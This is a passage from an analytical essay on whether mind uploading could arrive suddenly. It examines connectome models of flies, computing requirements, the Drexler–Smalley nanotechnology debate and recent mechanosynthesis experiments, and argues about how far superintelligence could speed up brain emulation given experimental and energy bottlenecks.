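None of these digital flies can learn. The synapses in Shiu's model never change, Andregg said that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories, and Berg's map shows a single moment in one fly's life. A living male fly remembers being rejected by a female. An uploaded person with the same limitation as the digital flies might wake up with all their old memories but never form another lasting one. Januszewski and Jain report some progress in the elephantnose fish, where researchers combined a map of part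 of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns.

### What the wiring leaves out

The biggest gap is between structure and function. A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers have had a worm's complete wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Shiu and colleagues point to recent experiments in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses.

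Researchers could record the neurons in action before taking the brain apart, but this gets much harder as brains get bigger. Young zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can image most of their neurons at once, though only about once a second. In a mouse, scattered light hides individual cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. In people, surgeons have used a single probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, or about one in every 860 million in the brain, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

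Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". They also suggest physics may limit how many neurons anyone can record at once. They don't rule it out forever, though, and they mention one speculative exception, "neural dust", which is tiny sensors scattered through the brain. Gradual replacement would get around the problem in a similar way, if anyone could build the devices.

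Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can take as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning to predict function from structure. Researchers would start with small animals and measure the wiring, the molecules, the activity, and what happens when they switch particular neurons on or off. They would use these measurements to train a model that predicts how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins. Then they would apply the model to a human brain whose activity nobody had recorded in detail.

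Some early results are encouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion in video. The model's neurons, about 45,000 in all, shared 734 adjustable numbers. The researchers didn't fit the model to recordings of real neurons, but many of its neurons came to respond to the same kinds of motion as the corresponding neurons in real flies.

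Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice, without using data on how the neurons were wired. They then adapted it to each mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. The adapted network predicted the activity of a mouse's neurons better than a network trained on that mouse alone. If brains have this much in common, much of the information needed to upload someone could come from studying other people.

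However, when another team trained a model to predict activity in a zebrafish's brain, adding recordings from two other fish didn't help. Zanichelli and colleagues think this single attempt is weak evidence about whether the approach will succeed in the long run.

Molecular labels could supply some of the missing information. After expanding tissue, researchers can stain it with antibodies that stick to particular proteins, and one team has seen more than 20 proteins in the same mouse brain sample this way. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, which work like barcodes. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the viruses have to reach the neurons while they are alive, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying. Antibodies avoid this problem because they work on dead tissue.

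The main doubt is whether rules learned in a fish or a mouse would hold in a person. Neurons in one part of the monkey cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than similar neurons in mice, so the details vary even among mammals. Researchers could check the rules on human brain tissue left over from surgery, which they can keep alive for a while and measure neuron by neuron. These tests would cover only a few types of neuron from a few parts of the brain.

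Researchers can already try an easier test, which is to predict the activity of a zebrafish's brain from its wiring. Januszewski and Jain report that their team has released an early version of a dataset with both from the same fish, so researchers can compare their predictions with what the neurons did. If they can't do this in a transparent fish with 100,000 neurons, they are unlikely to manage it in a person.

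Others are starting with people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though some doubt that it is feasible or useful. Since nobody can record all the neurons in a living person, such a model couldn't copy a brain neuron by neuron. Even if it works, it will probably be more like the language model trained on a diary than like an emulation.

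### Running a human brain

The computing power an upload needs depends mostly on how much detail matters. For mice, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures come from modeling a neuron as a single point, and the higher ones from dividing it into five compartments.

If human neurons need the same, modeling all 86 billion would take about 26 to 340 quadrillion calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The fastest supercomputers already do more than a quintillion calculations a second, three times the upper figure. Holding the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 graphics chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each.

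That sounds far more manageable than the million or so chips suggested by the existing human-scale simulation. The difference comes largely from communication, because neurons on different chips constantly exchange signals and a chip can spend much of its time waiting for them. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main limits are now memory and the links between chips, rather than raw calculating speed. A machine designed for the job might therefore need thousands of chips instead of a million. But the human-scale simulation had only 47.8 trillion synapses, while estimates for a real brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion, so the memory estimate could be too low.

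An upload would need far too much computation if it had to simulate individual atoms. Such simulations usually cover a few microseconds at most, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone could simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect emulations to use much simpler models of neurons, and the fly results give some support for this.

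The Blue Brain Project shows that a huge simulation can still be a long way from an emulation. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The project's most important recent model represents part of a young rat's cortex in great detail, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

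But the team had no connectome to copy, so they filled a virtual piece of cortex with realistic neurons, put synapses where the branches came close together, and removed enough synapses to match the densities seen in real rats. The resulting wiring is plausible, but it doesn't reproduce any particular rat's. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised this method for producing a brain that is realistic only in a statistical sense. The model's activity does resemble that of living animals, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model produces it in the same way.

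Markram also helped launch the European Union's Human Brain Project in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Simulating a human brain was one of its original goals. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management, and the project later changed its leaders and priorities. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and computing tools but no simulated human brain.

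These projects are a good reason to distrust confident dates, and to ask where a model's wiring came from before being impressed by its size. They are weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible, since both began before anyone had mapped even a fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, which may partly explain the slow progress.

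### Checking that the upload is the right person

Even if an emulation runs, talks and says it feels fine, someone still has to find out whether it is the person who was scanned. Zanichelli and colleagues leave personality and consciousness out of their report, and they say researchers don't yet have standard tests for judging an emulation. Eon Systems is drafting a framework for measuring how faithful an upload is.

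Researchers haven't yet tested the fly models on this problem. The wiring in Shiu's model came from one fly, but the experiments that confirmed its predictions used other flies. The 91% figure therefore shows that the model captured something fruit flies have in common, but not whether it captured that particular fly. A patient's family would not recognize an upload that reproduced only what all people have in common.

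Flies could provide a fair test, because even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Researchers could record a fly's preference over several days, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map turns the same way. Guessing would get at least 15 of 20 flies right only about 2% of the time, so 20 flies would be enough for a convincing result. But checking each brain map would take 33 person-years, or 660 for all 20, so this test probably has to wait for better tracing software.

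Memories would be easier to check in a person. Before the scan, the patient could write down things they had never told anyone and seal the list in an envelope. A language model trained on their emails could only guess at the contents. If the upload knew them, that would be strong evidence that the scan had captured at least some of the patient's memories.

Character would be harder to test, since people behave differently from day to day and relatives might accept a good imitation. Engineers would also have to watch the upload for months, because a small error in how its synapses change might only show after that much learning. If the upload failed, they could go back to the stored images, correct the model and start again, but each failed attempt might be a confused or suffering person.

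## Whether uploading needs molecular nanotechnology

People who expect sudden universal uploading usually rely on molecular nanotechnology for two things. Tiny machines would enter living brains and read or replace the neurons, so the brains wouldn't need to be sliced up. Factories that copy themselves would make scanners and computers for billions of people within months. Critics often attack both ideas at once, but an objection that rules out the brain machines may not rule out the factories, which could operate in a cold vacuum chamber instead of living tissue.

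The brain machines would have to be numerous as well as small. Chalmers thought gradual replacement might take hours, months or years. If each device needed an hour per neuron, one device would take nearly ten million years to process a brain's 86 billion neurons. To finish in 30 days, each patient would need about 120 million devices working at once, and eight billion patients would need nearly 10¹⁸. Making that many would require mass production far beyond today's, so the brain machines probably depend on the self-copying factories too.

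### Drexler's self-copying assembler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such factories in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His basic machine is an "assembler", a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring it small molecules. The arm follows instructions on a tape and presses each molecule against the right spot on an unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. Repeating this produces parts for larger machines, including more assemblers.

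Drexler assumed that an assembler's arm could place a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules. He thought this was modest because smaller things can move faster. An insect's wing is about a thousand times shorter than a human arm and beats about a thousand times as often, and an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter. But a one-tonne scanner contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms, and a single arm would need more than 300 trillion years to place them all, so the assemblers would first have to copy themselves.

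He estimated that a complete replicator, with its tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer, would contain less than 150 million atoms. To be safe he rounded this up to a billion:

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

Each replicator takes about 17 minutes to copy itself. Because the copies also make copies, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The original working alone would make only 36 copies in that time. In less than a day the replicators would weigh a ton, provided they didn't run out of chemicals. They could then take new instructions and build a ton of something else.

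Drexler knew that heat would limit this. A sheet of arms working at the basic speed would take over a year to build a slab one metre thick, and arms fast enough to do it in a day might be destroyed by their own heat. He proposed making small blocks elsewhere and stacking them like bricks.

Everyone could be uploaded quickly even with a doubling time much longer than 17 minutes. Given enough energy and raw material, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself once a week, 600 times slower than Drexler's replicator, would become more than eight billion factories in 33 weeks. So the sudden view could still be right if Drexler was much too optimistic about speed, but not if the machines can't work at all.

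### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that a mechanical arm couldn't build things by placing single atoms. He said the arm would need several fingers to control all the nearby atoms, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters that Smalley and Drexler later exchanged in a chemistry magazine.

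Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, don't need fingers either.

Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that enzymes work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. He argued that an assembler that relied on them couldn't build a computer, and that any other kind would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

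Drexler answered by proposing "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors and arms, rather than random motion in water, bring molecules together. This would happen inside a desktop factory, without enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

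Drexler had the stronger argument about Smalley's "fingers" objection, because his designs didn't use fingers. Smalley was right that needing water limits what enzymes can build, but that isn't evidence against a dry method. Their main disagreement was over how many reactions a dry method could perform, and they couldn't settle that by exchanging letters.

Three years later, a National Research Council committee reviewing the US nanotechnology programme reached a similar view in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but concluded that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee wanted funding to go to researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

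It compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later.

### Heat, friction and sticky surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote the nanotechnology essay in IEEE Spectrum's singularity issue, objected mainly to Drexler's style of engineering. In *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World, he explained why a submarine shrunk to fit in the bloodstream would fail. At that size, the fluid's viscosity matters far more than momentum. Molecules would constantly batter the submarine, and its own parts would bend and shake. Surfaces also attract each other strongly at that scale, so it would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

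Living cells cope with the jostling and stickiness because they are made of soft materials that evolved to make use of both. Jones called such devices "soft machines", also the title of his book on the subject. He thought Drexler's rigid gears and bearings were the approach least likely to produce results, though he didn't think they broke any physical law. His IEEE Spectrum essay, *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008), described the hope that nanobots would swim through people's brains and upload their memories. He didn't expect nanotechnology to bring about such a transformation in the next century.

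In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones turned his doubts into questions that researchers could test. Some very small diamonds form a surface layer like graphite, so a diamond gear might not keep its shape. Heat makes parts wobble, which could ruin a mechanism that needs a close fit. Where Jones could compare Drexler's estimates of friction with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The factory would also have to let in raw materials while keeping out almost every stray molecule of water and oxygen. It would need a motor, which Drexler had only sketched, and researchers would need a way to develop the technology from existing tools.

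Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's best-known allies, called several of the problems in Jones's essay "research challenges, not showstoppers". In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), they wrote that most tiny diamonds don't turn to graphite if other atoms cap their surfaces properly. Experiments had also shown that two surfaces whose atoms don't line up can slide over each other with very little friction. As for the lack of results, they said there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond nanomachines.

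Heat is also less of an obstacle to precise positioning than it sounds. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed out that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips to within an atom at room temperature for decades. But the tip is held by a large, stable instrument, and a complete nanoscale machine would have no such support.

In the comments under Jones's 2008 blog post *Coming soon (or not)*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov pointed out that assemblers would never have to enter the body, because they could stay in the factory and build tougher medical robots, perhaps a micrometre across. He thought a factory that automatically made solar cells and more factories would pay for itself even if it needed a high vacuum and liquid helium.

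Jones answered that he knew this, but the medical robots would still need power, sensing and computing inside warm, wet tissue. He said their designers wanted to use the same rigid mechanisms to provide them. He also said that industrial processes needing an extreme vacuum or liquid helium were "very, very painful and expensive".

Anissimov seems right about the factories, since companies keep building chip plants, which are also extremely expensive. Jones's argument is much stronger for the brain machines, because engineers can't choose the temperature of a patient's brain.

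Soft machines might do some of the work in the brain instead. Jones told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he was more optimistic about soft machines, including those made of DNA, than about hard ones. The fatty particles in mRNA vaccines already carry genetic instructions into human cells. E11 Bio's barcoding viruses, which label neurons, are also a soft technology. But recording everything a neuron does is much harder than labelling it, and replacing it is harder still.

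### What laboratories can build in 2026

The experiments the National Research Council asked for have begun. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies published two sets of results in May and June 2026, with Freitas and Merkle among the many co-authors.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp needle moves over a surface. CBN reversed this arrangement, and its researchers stand three-legged molecules on a piece of silicon and lower a flat silicon chip towards them. Each molecule acts as the needle that images the chip and also as a tool, carrying at its top a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers knock off the iodine with a voltage, switch the voltage off, and bring the chip closer until the carbon bonds to it. When they pull the chip away, the carbon's bond to the tool breaks and the carbon stays on the chip.

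In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method on hydrogen-coated silicon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms to make a landing site, then placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They could also add a second pair to the first, making a chain of four atoms. The hardest step they tested, building such a chain next to another, worked in 27 of 32 attempts (84%). Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms. They did all of this at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

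On bare silicon, with no prepared site, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, then made a tool to remove silicon atoms. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which grips the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

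These results support Drexler against Smalley on one point. The reactions worked without fingers, enzymes or water, and when one gave the wrong product, the researchers fixed it by changing the tool, as Drexler had said they should. But Smalley's list is still short, and includes adding a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair, removing a silicon atom, and removing a hydrogen atom.

The success at 77 kelvin is also mildly encouraging for work at higher temperatures, because atoms at body temperature vibrate only about twice as far as they do in liquid nitrogen. However, the rate of unwanted reactions rises much more steeply with temperature than the size of the vibrations does.

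The error rates are far too high for a replicator. At a 93% success rate per step, a pattern of nine carbon pairs would succeed on the first attempt about half the time, and a pattern of a hundred pairs about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below about 2%, and Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms. Errors don't have to ruin the product if the machine can find and fix them, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms.

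The gap in speed is even bigger. Cowie and colleagues moved the chip 50 trillionths of a metre closer at a time, took an image after each step, and needed a fresh tool for every carbon pair. If they could place one pair a minute, placing a billion atoms would take them about 950 years, compared with Drexler's 1,000 seconds.

Removing atoms can be faster. *Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2024) describes stripping hydrogen from silicon along a line at 10 nanometres a second, or roughly 50 atoms a second at most. That is 20,000 times slower than Drexler's arm, and the technique only draws patterns on a surface. Joseph Lyding, the electrical engineer who pioneered it, wrote in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) that after 30 years it was still the only tool available for making things on silicon with atomic resolution.

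Soft machines are ahead in some ways. Chemists can design DNA strands that fold themselves into planned shapes, and trillions of copies can form in one test tube. In 2017 a team at the California Institute of Technology reported a walking DNA machine that sorted six molecules on a tiny board, though it took about a day. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and his laboratory now designs them with AI. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so self-copying at Drexler's speed is possible.

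But uploading billions of people would take computers, which bacteria don't make. Drexler suggested using soft machines to build the first hard ones, and Yudkowsky's plan to start from mail-order proteins needs the same step. Jones wrote that he didn't see how anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones, because the two kinds need incompatible environments and designs.

### Whether AI could get there quickly

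Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones considered why it hadn't arrived. Some supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment, but Jones doubted this, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career and because quarrels among American scientists wouldn't have stopped China. He thought AI might plausibly solve the remaining problems quickly if only politics had held the field back, but if Drexler's designs took the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help".

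CBN's experiments suggest where more intelligence would help. When the researchers pulled the germanium tool away from the chip, either of two bonds could break. Their calculated strengths differed by only 0.03 electronvolts out of about 5.2, too little to predict reliably which would break. With the carbon tool the difference was ten times larger, and the team correctly predicted that the tool would tend to remove silicon. A very capable AI could search thousands of possible tools for ones with similarly large differences, and might calculate small differences more accurately.

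It would still have to test them. Going from 18 atoms to a billion takes about 26 doublings, which would be 26 years at one doubling a year, or a little over two years at one a month. Nobody has shown that progress would happen at either rate. A replicator also needs motors, conveyors and a computer, as well as atoms in the right places.

### Uploading without nanomachines

If Drexler's machines turn out to be impossible, some kinds of uploading become much harder, but others hardly change.

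| Outcome | Machines inside living brains | Factories that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| One person uploaded from a preserved brain | not needed | not needed |
| Billions uploaded from preserved brains over several decades | not needed | perhaps not needed |
| Billions uploaded from preserved brains within a few years | not needed | probably needed, in some form |
| Billions uploaded by gradual replacement within a few years | needed | needed |

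Jones makes a separate case against uploading a preserved brain in his e-book *Against Transhumanism*. He thinks the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, not the neuron. Engineers can simulate a chip without following its atoms because they designed it in separate layers, but nothing in evolution required the brain to have such layers. If Jones is right, even an unlimited supply of scanners wouldn't help much. The fruit fly model's success is some evidence against his view, but only for a few simple behaviours.

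A less exotic possibility for the factories is ordinary robots that build more robots. A scanner doesn't need every atom in the right place, so making one doesn't require an assembler. Drexler considered ordinary self-copying factories in 1986, and the main difficulty he saw was that a factory has to make every part it contains, including computer chips, which take enormous equipment to produce. An assembler avoids this problem because its parts are atoms, which come ready-made. He noted that engineers in NASA-sponsored studies had proposed a compromise for industry in space, with machines that would make most of their own parts and receive their chips from Earth.

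Existing industry can also grow very fast for a while without copying itself. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year, partly by converting car factories and hiring millions of workers. But output rose by only about 12% in the final year. A crash programme to build brain scanners could grow in the same way until it ran out of factories to convert, after which the robots would have to build new ones.

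Their growth would then depend on the essential part that increased most slowly. Chip plants currently take several years to build. If robots could double everything else each year, but chip output doubled only every three years, a rollout that would otherwise take 22 years would take about 62. For a rollout to take six years, even the chip plants would have to double every three months.

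## Whether superintelligence would remove the obstacles together

Critics of sudden universal uploading often point out how many things have to go right. Destructive uploading needs six advances, from preserving a brain to checking the upload. Suppose each has a 50% chance of coming by 2050, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six by then is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

Defenders reply that one cause could produce all six. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in time. If it does, each advance has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has only 10%. Any single advance still has a 50% chance:

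0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The chance of getting all six, however, is now about 27%:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

Two people could therefore agree about every advance taken singly and still disagree 17-fold about uploading.

If the successes have a common cause, one also makes the others more likely. Someone who knew only that researchers had solved tracing should raise their estimate of the chance of solving imaging from 50% to 82%, because that success is evidence that superintelligence has arrived.

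The common-cause model suits this debate better, since both sides argue about what would follow superintelligence. If each of the six advances has a 90% chance once superintelligence exists, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. But that result depends heavily on the 90% figure. If superintelligence gave each advance only a 70% chance, the chance of all six would be 12%. If it gave five of them a 90% chance but couldn't help with the sixth, which stayed at 10%, the chance of all six would be 6%.

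### The last advance sets the date

Even if all six advances come, nobody can upload until the slowest one arrives. Suppose each takes five years on average after superintelligence, and is as likely to arrive in one month as in any other. The average wait for the earliest is ten months. The average wait for the last is over twelve years:

5 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙) = 12.25 years

If superintelligence made all six come ten times faster, the last would arrive after about 15 months. If it sped up only five, the wait would still be a little over five years, so defenders need it to speed up all six.

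The philosopher David Thorstad has made a similar argument about AI. According to Harris's summary of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, AI progress depends on many components, and any that is hard to speed up will hold back the rest. A commenter replied that the components can substitute for one another. For example, a company that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more.

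Some of that would work for uploading. Better tracing software might handle coarser images, which microscopes can take faster. But no software can recover a memory from a brain that decayed before anyone preserved it.

### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." He asked how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more of them once it runs out of planes.

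He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. Cells, animals and hardware can only work so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits get in the way. The laws of physics also limit what an AI can do.

Amodei still expected biology to go about ten times faster. He thought more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The idea for expansion microscopy, a technique used in brain mapping, also came late. Its gel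 is much like the absorbent material in disposable nappies, which manufacturers had used for decades before researchers published the technique in 2015.

He was open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He argued that experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and that researchers need several rounds of them to learn things nobody can work out by logic.

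Amodei also applied his tenfold estimate to neuroscience, yet put uploading outside the window. This suggests he thinks uploading is more than 50 to 100 years away at the ordinary human pace, or that society would delay it.

Chalmers roughly estimated that pace in reply to a critic who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These estimates, which he called seat-of-the-pants and meant to be conservative, total almost 300 years. That would shrink to nearly 30 years at ten times the human pace, and to between a year and a half and three years at Amodei's most extreme rate. The same amount of neuroscience could therefore fit either view, depending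 on the speed-up.

Amodei's later statements are about disease. In September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that he still expected this to take 5 to 10 years. In November, *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quoted him telling investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He was selling shares in his company at the time, which is a reason for caution. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible.

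If he is right about both disease and uploading, doctors will cure most diseases before anyone can upload, which would weaken the moral case for hurrying.

### How much of research is waiting

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explains Amodei's tenfold figure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a job. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

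overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The paper assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight, which has to come in sequence because each breakthrough builds on the last. However fast the routine work gets, science as a whole can't go more than ten times faster. The paper considers a tenfold speed-up of the routine work plausible, which would make science only 5.3 times faster overall, so a century of progress would take 19 years.

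The larger problem is that the paper treats insights as the slow part of research. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at having insights, even when they have to come one after another. But the routine work includes running assays, and Amodei thought that experiments on cells and animals might have a minimum duration. How long a superintelligence would take therefore depends on the share of research time spent waiting for things to happen. If neuroscience needs a century and only 1% of it is unavoidable waiting, a superintelligence could finish in a little over a year. If 20% is waiting, it would need at least 20 years.

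Nobody has measured that share for brain emulation, but the waits in some laboratories are long. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how scientists use AI in physical work, describes a doctoral student in neuroscience who spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building implants by hand to record their neurons. He then operates on the rats and runs the trials. He is reluctant to rely on AI even for advice, because one mistake in surgery could kill a rat and waste months of training.

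Faster thinking wouldn't train the rats any sooner, but robots might build the implants in a day, and a laboratory could keep hundreds of trained rats ready for the next experiment. Much of the student's nine months is due to working alone on a small budget.

### Ways to wait less

Defenders can argue that researchers could get the same knowledge with less waiting by running many experiments at once, choosing them better, or replacing some with simulations. Amodei mentions all three methods.

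Parallel work can save a lot of time when the candidates are known. Suppose one of a million possible settings for a model neuron is correct, and each yes-or-no test takes nine months. A laboratory that runs one test at a time can halve the possibilities with each test, so it needs 20 tests, or 15 years. A thousand laboratories that divide the possibilities among them can cut the number to a thousandth in each round, so they need two rounds, or 18 months. The actual saving would be smaller, because real results are much noisier and the right answer often isn't among the candidates.

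*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how an AI might get that many laboratories. Contract research companies already run experiments for customers, and an AI could order them much as a programmer calls software. But it would soon use up the existing capacity, and somebody would have to build more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that automated laboratories need fast computers on site to control their robots safely, and that the supply of chips and energy limits how far AI science can grow.

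Simulation is harder to judge. Amodei cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has spared biologists many experiments. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, and nobody has comparable records of how neurons behave. Relying on simulation would also be circular, because an accurate simulation of living neurons is what researchers would be trying to build. They would need experiments on real fish to make the first emulated fish, which could then replace many later experiments.

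None of these methods shortens an individual attempt. Suppose engineers must upload a fish, then a mouse, then a person, and that one attempt takes three months for the fish, a year for the mouse and two years for the person. With four attempts at each, the first human upload comes after 13 years. If better planning halves the number of attempts, it comes after six and a half years. Even if every first attempt works, it takes more than three years. Imaging a person in two years would also require between 80,000 and 350,000 of today's microscopes.

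A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to shorten or avoid these delays. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats them as fixed, but Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around more and more of them over time. Uploading everyone within a few years would still require a way around every serious delay, and finding those ways also takes time.

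### Electricity for eight billion uploads

Intelligence can improve some machines much more than others. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, one side points out that electric motors, pumps and power lines are already around 90% efficient, so no designer could double their efficiency. A commenter called these examples cherry-picked. Real heat pumps, for instance, fall far short of a perfect one, which would deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity when it is 10°C colder outside than inside.

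Computers for uploads have even more room to improve. If each person needed a million of today's chips at 700 watts apiece, eight billion uploads would use about 30 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each upload used only 20 watts, as a biological brain does, they would need 160 gigawatts in total, which less than two years of new solar panels could supply at the current rate of installation.

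Even if computers could run each uploaded person on one kilowatt, far less than today's would need, generating enough electricity for everyone would take a long time. Eight billion uploads would need more than twice the world's present electricity output. Installing solar panels at the current rate would take about 80 years to supply that much. If yearly installations doubled every three years, roughly as they have recently, it would take about 13 years. So better chip designs, which intelligence can help with, might matter more than faster construction.

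### What mathematics and a drug trial show

Mathematics gives the best evidence that AI can do decades of thinking in months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The new rate is more than 60 times the average for those earlier years.

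In medicine, by contrast, a drug found with AI can still take years to reach approval. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage of testing before approval. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

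Insilico needed about 18 months to choose a biological target and design the molecule. Testing in people began in late 2021 and, by the investigator's estimate, will take about eight or nine years. An AI that designed the drug instantly would have shortened the project by only about a seventh.

These examples differ mainly in how researchers check an answer. A computer can check a proof soon after finding it, but it can't find out what a drug does to a patient's lungs over a year. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that how much a field speeds up will depend on how quickly it can test results, with theoretical fields ahead. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that a laboratory could run AI agents for millions of hours and make little progress if its experiments couldn't keep up.

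*Agon* (2026) reports a small example of these obstacles. An automated research system evaluated 22 AI models of single cells over 298 rounds of work on a computational biology project. It used only three datasets, partly because a person had to request access to others through a website. A superintelligence could fill in the request forms, but it would still depend on the measurements people had chosen to make.

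The mathematics doesn't show that biology will follow, and the trial doesn't show that it can't. Rentosertib is an ordinary kind of drug from an AI far short of superintelligence, and a drug with a dramatic effect could get through testing much faster. Uploading also isn't a drug. It combines tasks that resemble proving a theorem with others that resemble running a trial:

| Advance | What more thinking could speed up | What would still take time |
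|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain | choice of chemicals and methods | tests on animals and donated brains |
| Imaging it | microscope design | building the microscopes and scanning |
| Tracing the neurons | almost everything | running the software |
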